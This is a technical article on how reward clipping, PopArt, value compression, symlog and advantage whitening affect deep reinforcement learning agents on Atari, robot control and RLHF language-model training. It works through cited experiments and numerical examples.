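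1. Update two running averages, $\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y$ and $\nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2$, and set $\sigma^2 = \nu - \mu^2$. Here $\beta$ is a step size and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.
2. Adjust the last layer's weights $w$ and bias $b$ to cancel the change: $w \leftarrow (\sigma_{\text{old}}/\sigma_{\text{new}})\,w$ and $b \leftarrow (\sigma_{\text{old}}\,b + \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}$.
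3. Train the network's output towards $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$.

The prediction in points is always $\sigma$ times the output, plus $\mu$. Suppose $\mu = 10$, $\sigma = 2$ and the output for some state is 1.5, so the prediction is 13. A large target then moves the statistics to $\mu = 20$ and $\sigma = 10$. Without step 2, the prediction for that state would jump to 35, although nothing new has happened there. Step 2 changes the output to −0.7, so the prediction stays at 13.

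The statistics are updated with each new target before the network trains on it, so the normalized target never exceeds $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in absolute value. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the limit is about 100, however large the reward.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the effect of step 2 on a small regression problem. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary numbers, but one in every 1,000 samples had a target of 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate ten times smaller than the other methods to handle these spikes. Normalizing without step 2 allowed the larger rate, but each spike spoiled the predictions for the small numbers. PopArt allowed the larger rate without spoiling those predictions.

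### Which games gained and which lost

On Atari, they compared standard Double DQN with a version that used PopArt and clipped neither rewards nor errors. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, and they then tested the best agent for each game over 100 episodes. The scores include these:

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | PopArt, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
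| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |

PopArt did at least as well as reward clipping on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100, the median difference was only +0.4 and the mean difference +34, but scores on individual games rose or fell substantially. In Ms. Pac-Man, the unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts, which the game's scoring rewards.

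The losses seem to have different causes. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at everything else, and scored more over a whole game because its strategy was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues blame the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the unclipped agent maximized the right reward over too short a horizon.

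The unclipped agent scored below random play in Star Gunner (589), Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor. These results look more like failed learning than a different strategy.

In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul and colleagues name Skiing and Bowling as games that clipping can make impossible to solve, yet the clipped agent did better on Skiing in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. Schaul and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Skiing gives large negative rewards at every step, so a value network whose predictions start near zero is far off. In their experiments it could take 500 million frames to become accurate, while van Hasselt and colleagues stopped at 200 million. Starting the network's bias at the average return sped up learning, and the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames.

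*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) set a harder problem, with one agent learning all 57 games at once. A game with large scores can then drown out the others in the shared network. The median human-normalized scores were:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA (baseline) | about 60% | close to 0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110% | 101% |

PopArt normalizes each game separately, which also gives the network a separate value output for each game. The researchers therefore ran another baseline with separate outputs but no normalization, and concluded that the gain came from the rescaling. Even with PopArt, clipping added another 9 points. Since scale was no longer much of a problem, at least part of that difference may arise because clipping makes the goal easier.

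### Compressing the values instead of the rewards

Another approach is to keep raw rewards and have the network learn a compressed version of the return. Pohlen and colleagues used the function

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01\,z$$

which grows roughly like a square root. The network stores $h$ of each action's value. To build a training target, the code takes the stored value of the best next action, undoes the compression, multiplies by $\gamma$, adds the raw reward, and compresses the sum again:

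$$h\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}(Q(s',a'))\right)$$

If the stored value for the next state is 10.05, which represents 100 points, and the reward is 50, then with $\gamma = 0.999$ the sum is $50 + 0.999 \times 100 = 149.9$ points, which is compressed to a new target of 12.8. Pohlen and colleagues call this operation the transformed Bellman operator.

Since $h$ always increases, the action with the highest compressed value also has the highest true value if the environment is deterministic, and the method then provably finds the optimal policy. The proof fails when outcomes are random, because the network learns the average of the compressed returns, not the compressed average. For example, a coin flip between 0 and 220 points is worth 110 on average, so it is a better choice than a certain 100 points. But $h(100)$ is 10.05, while the average of $h(0)$ and $h(220)$ is only 8.03, so compression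 makes the agent risk-averse and it would take the certain 100.

For stochastic environments, Pohlen and colleagues could prove only that the updates converge when $\gamma$ is small. With their $h$, the proof requires $\gamma$ below about 0.02, but they trained with 0.999. They left closing this gap to future work.

Their agent also learned from an expert's play and used an extra loss term to stay stable with such a long horizon. With the standard network, it matched or beat an average human on 39 of 42 games, compared with 31 for Ape-X DQN, the earlier agent whose distributed training system it borrowed. In Bowling it scored 216, above the expert's 149 and Ape-X DQN's 18. It also scored higher than Ape-X DQN on Kangaroo (47,677 against 1,416), but lower on Chopper Command (96,653 against 721,851) and Breakout (420 against 801). The two agents also differ in their use of expert data, their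 horizon and their number of parallel actors, which was smaller for the newer agent, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the reward treatment.

The ablation, on six games, isolates the effect of $h$ more cleanly, but it compares compressed with uncompressed values, both on raw rewards, and does not test clipping. Without $h$, the agent was stable but did significantly worse. PopArt also did significantly worse than $h$ in this agent. Pohlen and colleagues suspect that the expert data put highly rewarding states into the first batches, before PopArt's statistics had adapted. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compression of this kind had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, including in Agent57, then the state of the art.

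### A direct comparison

Schaul and colleagues compared clipping, PopArt, value compression and their own method, which divides the value errors by a statistic of rewards and returns. They trained R2D2, a DQN descendant with memory, for a billion frames on each of the 57 games, using one random seed. Clipping had a significantly higher mean score than the other methods. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mean depends heavily on a few games with enormous scores and there was only one seed.

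The same experiments cast some doubt on the original reason for clipping. Dividing the errors made little difference to the plain R2D2 agent, even though the unscaled losses varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter to the recent size of its gradients. If Adam already corrected for scale in this agent, clipping probably raised the mean score by changing the agent's goal to one that suits many Atari games.

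The researchers also tested a version of the agent with ten value outputs, five trained on clipped rewards and five on raw ones, each with a different discount factor. Before each episode, a selection rule picked the output most likely to give a high raw score. With the errors scaled, this agent did far better than the single-output versions, and the researchers attribute a good part of the gain to the option of following clipped rewards when that raises the raw score.

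The game Asterix shows a weakness in PopArt. The game's score counter has six digits, so it resets when the score reaches 1,000,000, and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt tracks recent statistics, so such an event makes its scale jump, and performance collapsed repeatedly. The sign rule would turn the same event into −1, the same reward as losing a single point.

### Symlog and clipping in PPO

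DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on the model's predictions, compresses values more strongly, with symlog:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

| Return | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ (Pohlen and colleagues) | 0.42 | 2.4 | 10 | 41 | 199 |
| symlog | 0.69 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |

Sullivan and colleagues, in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added symlog to PPO. The value model predicts the compressed return, and the compression is undone before computing advantages, so the advantages are still in raw points. Averaging causes the same problem as with $h$. For a state that leads to 0 or 220 points with equal probability, the value model would predict about 14 instead of 110. An error in the baseline alone would not bias the average gradient, but PPO's advantages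 also include predictions for later states, and errors in those can bias it.

The study added four other DreamerV3 methods. With two-hot encoding, the value model outputs a distribution over 255 bins instead of one number. Percentile scaling divides advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but only if that gap exceeds 1, so it never enlarges small, noisy advantages. One of the remaining two methods pulls the value model towards a moving average of its own outputs, and the other mixes 1 percent random choice into the policy.

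Sullivan and colleagues ran experiments on 57 Atari games with three seeds and on 35 simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with five seeds. On Atari with clipped rewards, adding all five methods made little difference to PPO. With raw rewards, plain PPO did much worse. Adding the five methods recovered most of the loss, but the result was still slightly worse than plain PPO with clipping. When they removed one method at a time on raw Atari rewards, performance dropped only without symlog. Two-hot encoding hurt performance in nearly all their tests. They conclude that clipping is a simple baseline that is "hard to beat."

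Raw rewards hurt plain PPO a lot but barely affected R2D2, even though both use Adam. A likely reason, which the study did not test, is that the policy and the value model share most of a network in Atari PPO. PPO standardizes the advantages, so the policy's gradient stays the same size whatever the scale of the rewards. The value model's gradient grows with the returns, and the best possible returns on these games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. If the value gradient is 1,000 times larger, the policy's gradient has almost no effect on how the shared layers change. The code then shrinks the combined gradient to a norm of at most 0.5, which makes the policy's part smaller too.

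The settings may also have favoured clipping. Sullivan and colleagues used the defaults of the library CleanRL, which match the Baselines settings for clipped Atari rewards. These include value clipping with a range of 0.1, which holds back a value model that has to predict returns in the thousands. Value clipping can cause the same problem on robot tasks. They ran an automatic search over the learning rate and two loss weights, but only with all five methods switched on, and it brought no improvement. It is therefore still unclear how well plain PPO could do on raw Atari rewards with its own tuning.

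### The clip at ±10

The robot-control version of Baselines clips rewards much more mildly, limiting them to between −10 and 10 after scaling. The ICLR Blog Track post found no clear evidence that this limit helps learning, and Engstrom and colleagues' ablations did not isolate its effect.

On tasks with steady rewards, the limit should rarely matter except in the first few steps, when the divisor is still tiny, but it can matter a lot when rewards are rare. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the only reward comes at the end, 1 for half of the episodes and 3 for the others. If the running sum is reset after each episode, it is zero on 999 steps out of 1,000, and its standard deviation is about 0.07. The scaled rewards are then about 14 and 42, and both are clipped to 10. The agent can no longer distinguish a reward of 3 from a reward of 1, as with the sign rule in Atari.

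Sparse rewards alone cause this, with the setting left at 10. The simplest check is to log the fraction of nonzero rewards that reach the limit. If it is more than a tiny share after the start of training, clipping has changed the task being optimized. Raising the limit restores the difference between the two rewards, but the value model must then predict returns of up to 42. A larger fixed divisor would shrink both rewards and keep their ratio of 3 to 1.

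## Whitening advantages over a batch

Reward scaling and reward clipping act before the value model learns anything from the data. The Baselines PPO code rescales once more at the end, when the advantages are ready and the policy update is about to start. This operation, advantage whitening, subtracts the mean of the advantages in a batch and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A + 10^{-8}}$$

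$\bar A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation, and the small constant prevents division by zero. Only the policy loss uses $\tilde A_t$, so the value model's targets stay the same.

Implementations differ in which advantages they whiten together. PPO collects a batch of data, splits it into minibatches, and takes a gradient step on each. Baselines whitens each minibatch separately, as the ICLR Blog Track post notes. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) starts from settings close to the Baselines defaults for robot tasks, with a batch of 2,048 steps and minibatches of 64. The mean of 64 independent advantages typically differs from the mean of the whole batch by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Baselines also reshuffles the steps before each pass over the batch, so an action with a nearly average advantage can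 get a positive whitened advantage in one pass and a negative one in the next.

Other implementations pool more data. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, computed the mean and standard deviation of the advantages over all 65,536 steps of an iteration, and over several iterations when they used smaller batches.

### Subtracting the mean

Suppose a minibatch contains three advantages, 3, 2 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation 0.82, so the whitened advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. All three actions did better than the value model predicted, but after whitening, the policy update makes the first more likely and the third less likely, and the second has no effect on it.

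For a plain policy gradient, this apparent mistake averages out. Suppose that in some state the policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and the advantages are 3 for left and 1 for right. The policy has one parameter, and increasing it raises the probability of left. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 when the agent goes left and −0.5 when it goes right.

| Action | Gradient of log-probability | Raw advantage | Raw contribution | Advantage minus 2 | New contribution |
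|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +0.5 | 3 | +1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Average | | | +0.5 | | +0.5 |

Raw and mean-subtracted advantages push the policy towards left with the same average strength, because any number that does not depend on the action drops out of the average, as does the shift in a reward model's scores. With raw advantages, a sample of right pushes the policy towards right, but the larger push from samples of left outweighs it. After the subtraction, every sample pushes towards left. This removes the noise, which is the main reason to subtract a mean.

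The cancellation is not quite exact, because each advantage also contributes to the mean that the code subtracts from it. For $N$ independent samples, this multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/N$, which leaves its direction unchanged. With 64 samples, the expected gradient shrinks by about 1.6 percent.

Subtracting a constant from every reward favours short or long episodes, but subtracting one from every advantage does not, because the shift is the same whether an action ends the episode or continues it. It is therefore consistent for Baselines to subtract the mean from the advantages but not from the rewards.

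### Where PPO breaks the cancellation

Because PPO both clips probability ratios and reuses each batch, subtracting the mean advantage changes the expected update. Suppose that in some state the policy chooses left 90 percent of the time, and the advantages are +0.2 for left and −1.8 for right. These average to zero under the policy, as advantages should when the value model is accurate. If the other steps in the minibatch have higher advantages, the code might subtract 0.5, which gives −0.3 and −2.3. I leave out dividing by the standard deviation because it only scales both numbers by the same factor.

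Let $p$ be the new probability of left. Without ratio clipping, the objective for this state is

- $0.2p - 1.8(1-p) = 2p - 1.8$ with the raw advantages, and
- $-0.3p - 2.3(1-p) = 2p - 2.3$ after the subtraction.

Both grow at the same rate as $p$ rises, so subtracting the mean makes no difference. With PPO's clipping range of 0.2, the term for right stops changing once its probability has fallen by 20 percent, from 10 percent to 8, and only the term for left still changes. With the raw advantage of +0.2, the objective keeps growing, and the update pushes the probability of left toward 100 percent. With −0.3, the objective falls beyond that point, so it is highest when the probability of left is 92 percent. The update for the same state, with the same gap between the two actions, therefore depends on the other samples in the minibatch.

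At the first gradient step, every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped, so the effect of subtracting the mean still averages out. Subtracting the mean makes a difference only after later steps on the same data have moved the ratios. Andrychowicz and colleagues' base configuration makes ten passes over 32 minibatches, or 320 gradient steps per batch, so the ratios have plenty of time to move.

Reusing data also repeats its sampling errors. In a continuous control task the agent rarely visits the same state twice, so a batch may contain only one action near a given state, with no others to balance it. If that action's advantage is +1 and the batch mean is 2, whitening makes the advantage negative, and ten passes over the batch push the action's probability down until the ratio reaches 0.8. The raw advantage would have pushed the ratio up to 1.2. The error lasts at least until the next batch.

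The effect of subtracting the mean depends on the mean's size, which measures the value model's average error. If the model is accurate, the advantages of a policy's own actions average about zero, so there is little to subtract. At the start of training, a value model that outputs numbers near zero in a task with positive rewards makes almost every advantage positive, and subtracting the mean helps. But the subtraction corrects only the error that all states share. If the model predicts 2 too low in half of the states and 2 too high in the other half, the mean is zero and whitening corrects neither error.

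### Dividing by the standard deviation

Whitening turns both (0.02, −0.01, 0, −0.01) and (2, −1, 0, −1) into (1.63, −0.82, 0, −0.82). It removes the scale of the advantages, so a choice worth hundredths of a point affects the policy update as much as one worth whole points.

This is convenient when the size is arbitrary, as with Atari scores, but less so when the advantages are small because the policy has little left to learn. Much of what remains is then value-model error and sampling noise, which whitening enlarges to the same size as the strong signals from early in training. The constant in the denominator offers almost no protection, since it matters only when the standard deviation is about $10^{-8}$. The whitening function common in language-model code instead adds $10^{-8}$ to the variance, under the square root, so the constant starts to matter at a standard deviation of about $10^{-4}$.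 DreamerV3's percentile scaling avoids the problem because it never enlarges small advantages.

Tasks with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the value model predicts the success rate exactly, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus this prediction:

| Success rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation | Whitened, correct | Whitened, wrong |
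|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0.30 | +0.33 | −3.0 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 | +0.10 | −9.9 |

The raw advantage of a wrong answer never goes below −1, but its whitened advantage grows in magnitude as failures become rarer. If a few of the remaining failures are grading mistakes, each produces one of the largest updates in the batch.

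The problem is worse in batches with no failures. At a success rate of 99.9 percent, a batch of 1,024 answers contains no wrong answer about 36 percent of the time. The advantages then differ only because the value model predicted, say, 0.998 at one token and 0.9995 at another. Whitening scales these small differences up to the usual unit standard deviation, which gives some tokens in correct answers negative advantages because the value model's predictions were higher there.

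### A hidden change to the entropy bonus

The policy loss is rarely the only term in the objective. Suppose the code maximizes the PPO objective plus an entropy bonus $S$ with coefficient $c$. Because the PPO objective is proportional to the size of the advantages, dividing them by $\sigma_A$ divides it by $\sigma_A$ too:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_A}L^{\text{CLIP}}(\hat A - \bar A) + c\,S = \frac{1}{\sigma_A}\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}(\hat A - \bar A) + c\,\sigma_A\,S\right]$$

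The factor in front of the bracket does not affect which policy is best. Inside the bracket, the advantages are back in their original units and the entropy coefficient is $c\,\sigma_A$. With $c = 0.01$, the default for Atari, the effective coefficient is 0.05 when the advantages have a standard deviation of 5, and 0.001 when the standard deviation is 0.1.

If all the rewards double, $\sigma_A$ doubles too, so the entropy bonus keeps its relative weight, and a single coefficient can work across games with very different scores.

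The weight of the entropy bonus, measured in units of reward, also changes during a run, even without a schedule. As the policy improves and the advantages shrink, the bonus shrinks with them. A fixed bonus would eventually stop the policy from becoming more deterministic, once the remaining gain in reward was worth less than the entropy lost. With whitening, the policy can become more deterministic before it reaches that limit, because the bonus keeps shrinking with the advantages.

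The same algebra applies to every other term that the code adds after whitening:

- If the policy and the value model share layers, the value loss acts as though its coefficient were multiplied by $\sigma_A$.
- In the version of PPO that penalizes distance from the previous update's policy, the coefficient $\beta$ acts like $\beta\sigma_A$. As $\sigma_A$ falls, the penalty loosens relative to the advantages, and the policy can keep moving just as fast.
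- The usual KL penalty in RLHF is already part of each token's reward. It goes into the advantages together with the reward model's score, so whitening divides both by the same number and their balance stays as it was.

*Sequence-Level Agentic-RL with Convergence Guarantees*, the paper that introduces *SeeUPO* (2026), argues that whitening over a batch preserves the best policy of each update. Once the batch is collected, its mean and standard deviation do not depend on the candidate policy, so they cannot affect which candidate is best. The paper says that dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt lacks this property. The argument holds for the divisor unless the objective has another term with its own scale, such as an entropy bonus. It holds for the mean if the mean cancels out of the objective, which it does not under PPO's ratio clipping, as the example with left and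 right shows. Even where the argument holds, it covers only one update at a time, and the divisor changes between updates.

### What Adam already does

Most PPO code trains with the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. Each step is the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by the square root of the average squared gradient plus a small constant. If the whole loss becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the step stays the same. Hilton and colleagues point out that for small batches the denominator mostly measures noise in the gradient. That noise is also proportional to the advantages, so the factor still cancels.

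Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradients, but the small constant in its denominator limits this. Baselines sets the constant to $10^{-5}$, while PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$. A parameter whose gradients are typically around $10^{-5}$ takes steps about half as large as it would without the constant, so very small raw advantages can slow learning in Baselines. Whitening helps keep the gradients above that level.

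If Adam cancels a constant factor on the whole loss, any benefit of whitening must come from its other effects. Whitening removes the mean and changes the balance between the policy loss and the other terms. It also adjusts to each minibatch immediately, while Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps with the usual settings. Suppose the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in most minibatches and 0.1 in one. Without whitening, that minibatch's gradient is about ten times smaller and Adam's denominator hardly changes, so the minibatch contributes about a tenth as much as usual to the update. With whitening, it contributes as much as any other.

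Whitening scales up small advantages, which helps if they come from, say, a game level with low scores, but hurts if they come from a batch in which every answer was already right.

Adam's cancellation of gradient scale also weakens the common objection that whitening stops updates from shrinking as the policy approaches the optimum. If the advantages shrink tenfold over tens of thousands of steps, Adam's denominator shrinks with them, so updates from raw advantages do not shrink much either, at least until the gradients approach the small constant in the denominator. Whitened and raw updates differ mainly when the scale of the advantages changes suddenly from one batch to the next.

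### Evidence from control tasks and games

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks to compare over 50 design choices in PPO-like methods. They grouped related choices and sampled them at random together with the learning rate. One group contained per-minibatch advantage whitening, normalization of observations, normalization of the value model's targets, gradient clipping and observation clipping. They ran each configuration with three seeds and scored it by the median across seeds of the average return during training, which favours agents that learn quickly. For each choice they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, roughly what someone would get by trying 20 random configurations and keeping the best.

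Whitening advantages did not affect performance much. Normalizing the value model's targets, however, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. This fits the evidence on reward scaling, where the benefit also seemed to come through the value model, which advantage whitening does not act on.

However, the study's design made a small effect likely. The agents in these runs used Adam and no entropy bonus, so whitening had no bonus to reweight. Because the researchers also varied the learning rate and looked at the best configurations, they could not tell whether whitening reduces the harm from a badly chosen learning rate. A practitioner who uses one setting for many tasks may care more about that than about the best score after tuning.

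Hilton and colleagues studied the narrower question of how much data the statistics need. They wanted an agent to learn equally well from small and large batches after adjusting other settings to compensate. They tested a version of Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO that trains the policy and the value model in separate phases, on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They reduced the number of parallel copies of each game from 256 to one, dividing the batch by 4 each time. As the batches shrank, they averaged the whitening statistics over more iterations to keep them reliable.

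They then removed one adjustment at a time. The table shows how much more the final normalized return dropped without the adjustment, averaged over the games with three seeds. The column for Adam's step size is for comparison.

| Steps per iteration | Whitening statistics not adjusted | Adam step size not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | −0.014 | 0.046 |
| 4,096 | −0.033 | 0.347 |
| 1,024 | 0.054 | 0.621 |
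| 256 | 0.224 | 0.709 |

The effect of whitening was statistically significant only at 256 steps. Whitening did harm mainly in games with particularly noisy estimates of the standard deviation, and only when those estimates swung by a factor of about 10 or more. Hilton and colleagues recommend watching for such swings and computing the statistics over more iterations if they occur.

With one copy of a game, all 256 steps come from the same stretch of play. If rewards are rare, many stretches will contain none, and the advantages will be almost entirely errors in the value model. That would be the same problem as in a batch without wrong answers, but Hilton and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also kept whitening on throughout, so their experiment shows how to compute the statistics but not whether an agent needs whitening.

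Baselines uses minibatches of 64 steps, which are smaller than the batch that caused trouble here, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues saw little harm from them. One reason could be that shuffling mixes steps from the whole batch of 2,048, whereas Hilton and colleagues' smallest batches held only consecutive steps from one game. Robot tasks also give a reward at nearly every step, which may help.

### Evidence from language models

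Advantage whitening entered language-model training as part of existing PPO code. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They list advantage whitening among some two dozen implementation details, citing earlier PPO studies and OpenAI's 2019 code as justification. They ran an ablation for reward whitening, a separate operation, but not for advantage whitening. Their results therefore show that training can work with advantage whitening, but not whether it helps.

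Each update used 512 summaries of up to 53 tokens, so the whitening statistics came from as many as 27,000 tokens and were much less noisy than with the 64 steps used in robot control. The code put all the data in one minibatch and made four passes over it. On the first pass, the subtracted mean averages out as in a plain policy gradient, and ratio clipping can interfere only in the other three. The statistics give each token equal weight, so long summaries influence the mean and standard deviation more than short ones.

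Hugging Face's TRL library also whitens advantages in its PPO, and its developers claim this is important, according to *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025). The method in that paper learns the values of individual tokens and has no separate advantage to whiten. In experiments with models of about a billion parameters, it reached rewards similar to those of TRL's PPO on summarization and dialogue. A language model can evidently learn from human feedback without whitening, but the two methods differ in so many other ways that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening.

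*Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, contains a more direct comparison. The researchers used GRPO, which has no value model and compares several answers to the same prompt. They tried normalizing the advantages over a minibatch, normalizing them within the answers to one prompt, and leaving them unnormalized. They found no significant difference in evaluation scores or in how quickly the answers grew longer, and kept minibatch normalization. This result may not carry over to PPO, where whitening can enlarge the value model's errors.

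The most detailed test so far is in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* by Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), who investigated why training language models with a value model is often unstable. They started from the June 2026 default settings of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. Those defaults evidently include whitening over the batch, since removing it is one of the changes they made.

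Their first experiment was deliberately easy. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100 percent reward. Each of the 1,500 iterations made a single pass over 1,024 answers, split into four minibatches. To check generalization, they tracked accuracy on AIME 2025, a high-school maths competition, with 32 attempts per problem.

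They changed one component at a time and kept each change that helped. Before they got to whitening, they had already

- replaced PPO's ratio clipping with a limit on the absolute change in each token's probability,
- confined the value model's predictions to the range of possible rewards, and
- trained the value model directly on the final reward.

Training without whitening then reached a similar reward and held up better on AIME 2025. The raw advantages stayed small and stable, while the whitened ones grew during training. One possible reason, shown in the table of success rates above, is that the whitened advantage of a wrong answer grows in magnitude as wrong answers become rare.

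Qi and colleagues call whitening "fundamentally problematic" and give two arguments. The first is that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when the policy is nearly optimal. The growing advantages support this, and so does the similar training reward, because large updates on problems the model had already solved could do little except overfit. The claim that updates would fade without the division is less convincing if the optimizer was Adam or a variant of it, as is usual.

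They also argue that subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage negative, which hampers exploration. This can happen to individual samples, but in a plain policy gradient the effect averages out. A limit on probability changes can interfere with that averaging, but only after the first minibatch. Their code made one pass over four minibatches, so the effect was probably smaller than it would be with ten passes. The experiment removed both operations together, so it cannot separate their effects.

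In a larger experiment, the same model trained on about 40,300 problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. When Qi and colleagues put whitening back into a version of their method that worked well, the advantages grew again, but less than before. Leaving whitening out brought only "modest" gains, which they attribute to training that had not fully converged. This fits the first argument, because a model that still fails many problems has plenty of real differences to learn from. Removing the limit on value predictions, by comparison, slowed the rise in reward and lowered the AIME score.

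They also compared the finished method with a strong baseline on two 30-billion-parameter models and on a task where another model grades the answers against a rubric. The method did better, and on one of the large models the baseline stopped improving on AIME after 100 steps. But unlike the method, the baseline used whitening and left value predictions unlimited, so these results cannot be credited to removing whitening alone. The size of the gains is hard to judge because the paper shows learning curves without final scores and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

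The recommendation to train on raw advantages also depends on the reward. Qi and colleagues mostly used rewards between 0 and 1, where raw advantages are never larger than 1 and their size has a clear meaning. A reward model's scores have no fixed range, so without whitening, changing the reward model can alter the balance with an entropy bonus and make any fixed limit on the size of the gradient stricter or looser. A possible compromise, which Qi and colleagues did not test, is to divide advantages by a scale that has a minimum value, in the style of DreamerV3. This would still shrink large advantages to a standard size but keep small ones small.

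## Normalizing and clipping reward-model scores

The average level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues, who reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts, trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on the validation summaries was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds. Within one model, the scores had a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Changing the seed therefore tended to shift a model's average score by more than individual scores typically differed from that average.

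Score normalization removes this offset before reinforcement learning uses the scores. Some versions also change the scale, and some cut off the extremes.

### Four formulas

Let $r$ be the raw score of a response. Published RLHF work has used at least these replacements for it:

| Name | Score that PPO receives | Where the statistics come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed z-score | $(r - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$ | Responses of the starting model |
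| Reference shift | $r - \bar r_{\text{ref}}$ | Responses written by people |
| Batch z-score | $(r - \mu_B)/\sigma_B$ | The current batch |
| Running z-score with clip | $\text{clip}\left((r - \mu_H)/\sigma_H,\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$ | All scores so far in training |

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the fixed z-score to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They normalized the reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses to the task's prompts had mean 0 and variance 1, to keep the scale consistent across training. In some experiments, people kept comparing new responses while the policy trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random final layer. Without normalization, the offset and spread of the scores could have changed with each new reward model,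 which would have made PPO's rewards jump suddenly. The variation between Huang and colleagues' seeds suggests that such jumps could be large.

Dividing by the standard deviation discards information, because the gap between two raw scores reflects how often people prefer the better answer. A reward model that has learned little from its data gives all responses similar scores, and dividing by their small standard deviation stretches them to the same spread as a confident model's scores. The division also changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

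In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores, without rescaling them, so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score then means that a summary scored higher than the average reference. Huang and colleagues did the same by scoring all the references and storing the mean as a bias in the reward model's last layer. The PPO code then needs no extra step, and the value model, which is initialized as a copy of the reward model, can start with the same shift.

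The batch z-score needs no statistics computed in advance, but the same response can get a different score in every batch. The running z-score changes more slowly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses it in PPO-max, its recommended version of PPO for language models. PPO-max normalizes scores with the historical mean and variance, clips the result, and then adds the KL penalty.

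Suppose the starting policy's raw scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the references average 2.6. After training for a while, the policy's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A response with a raw score of 5.5 is then worth:

| Method | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed z-score | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Reference shift | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Batch z-score | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Running z-score, clipped at 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

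The later running value assumes equally many scores from both stages, which gives a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.97. The batch z-score makes the average reward zero in every batch, however good the policy becomes, so a useful training curve has to plot the raw scores. The value model also has to keep relearning the value of a good response.

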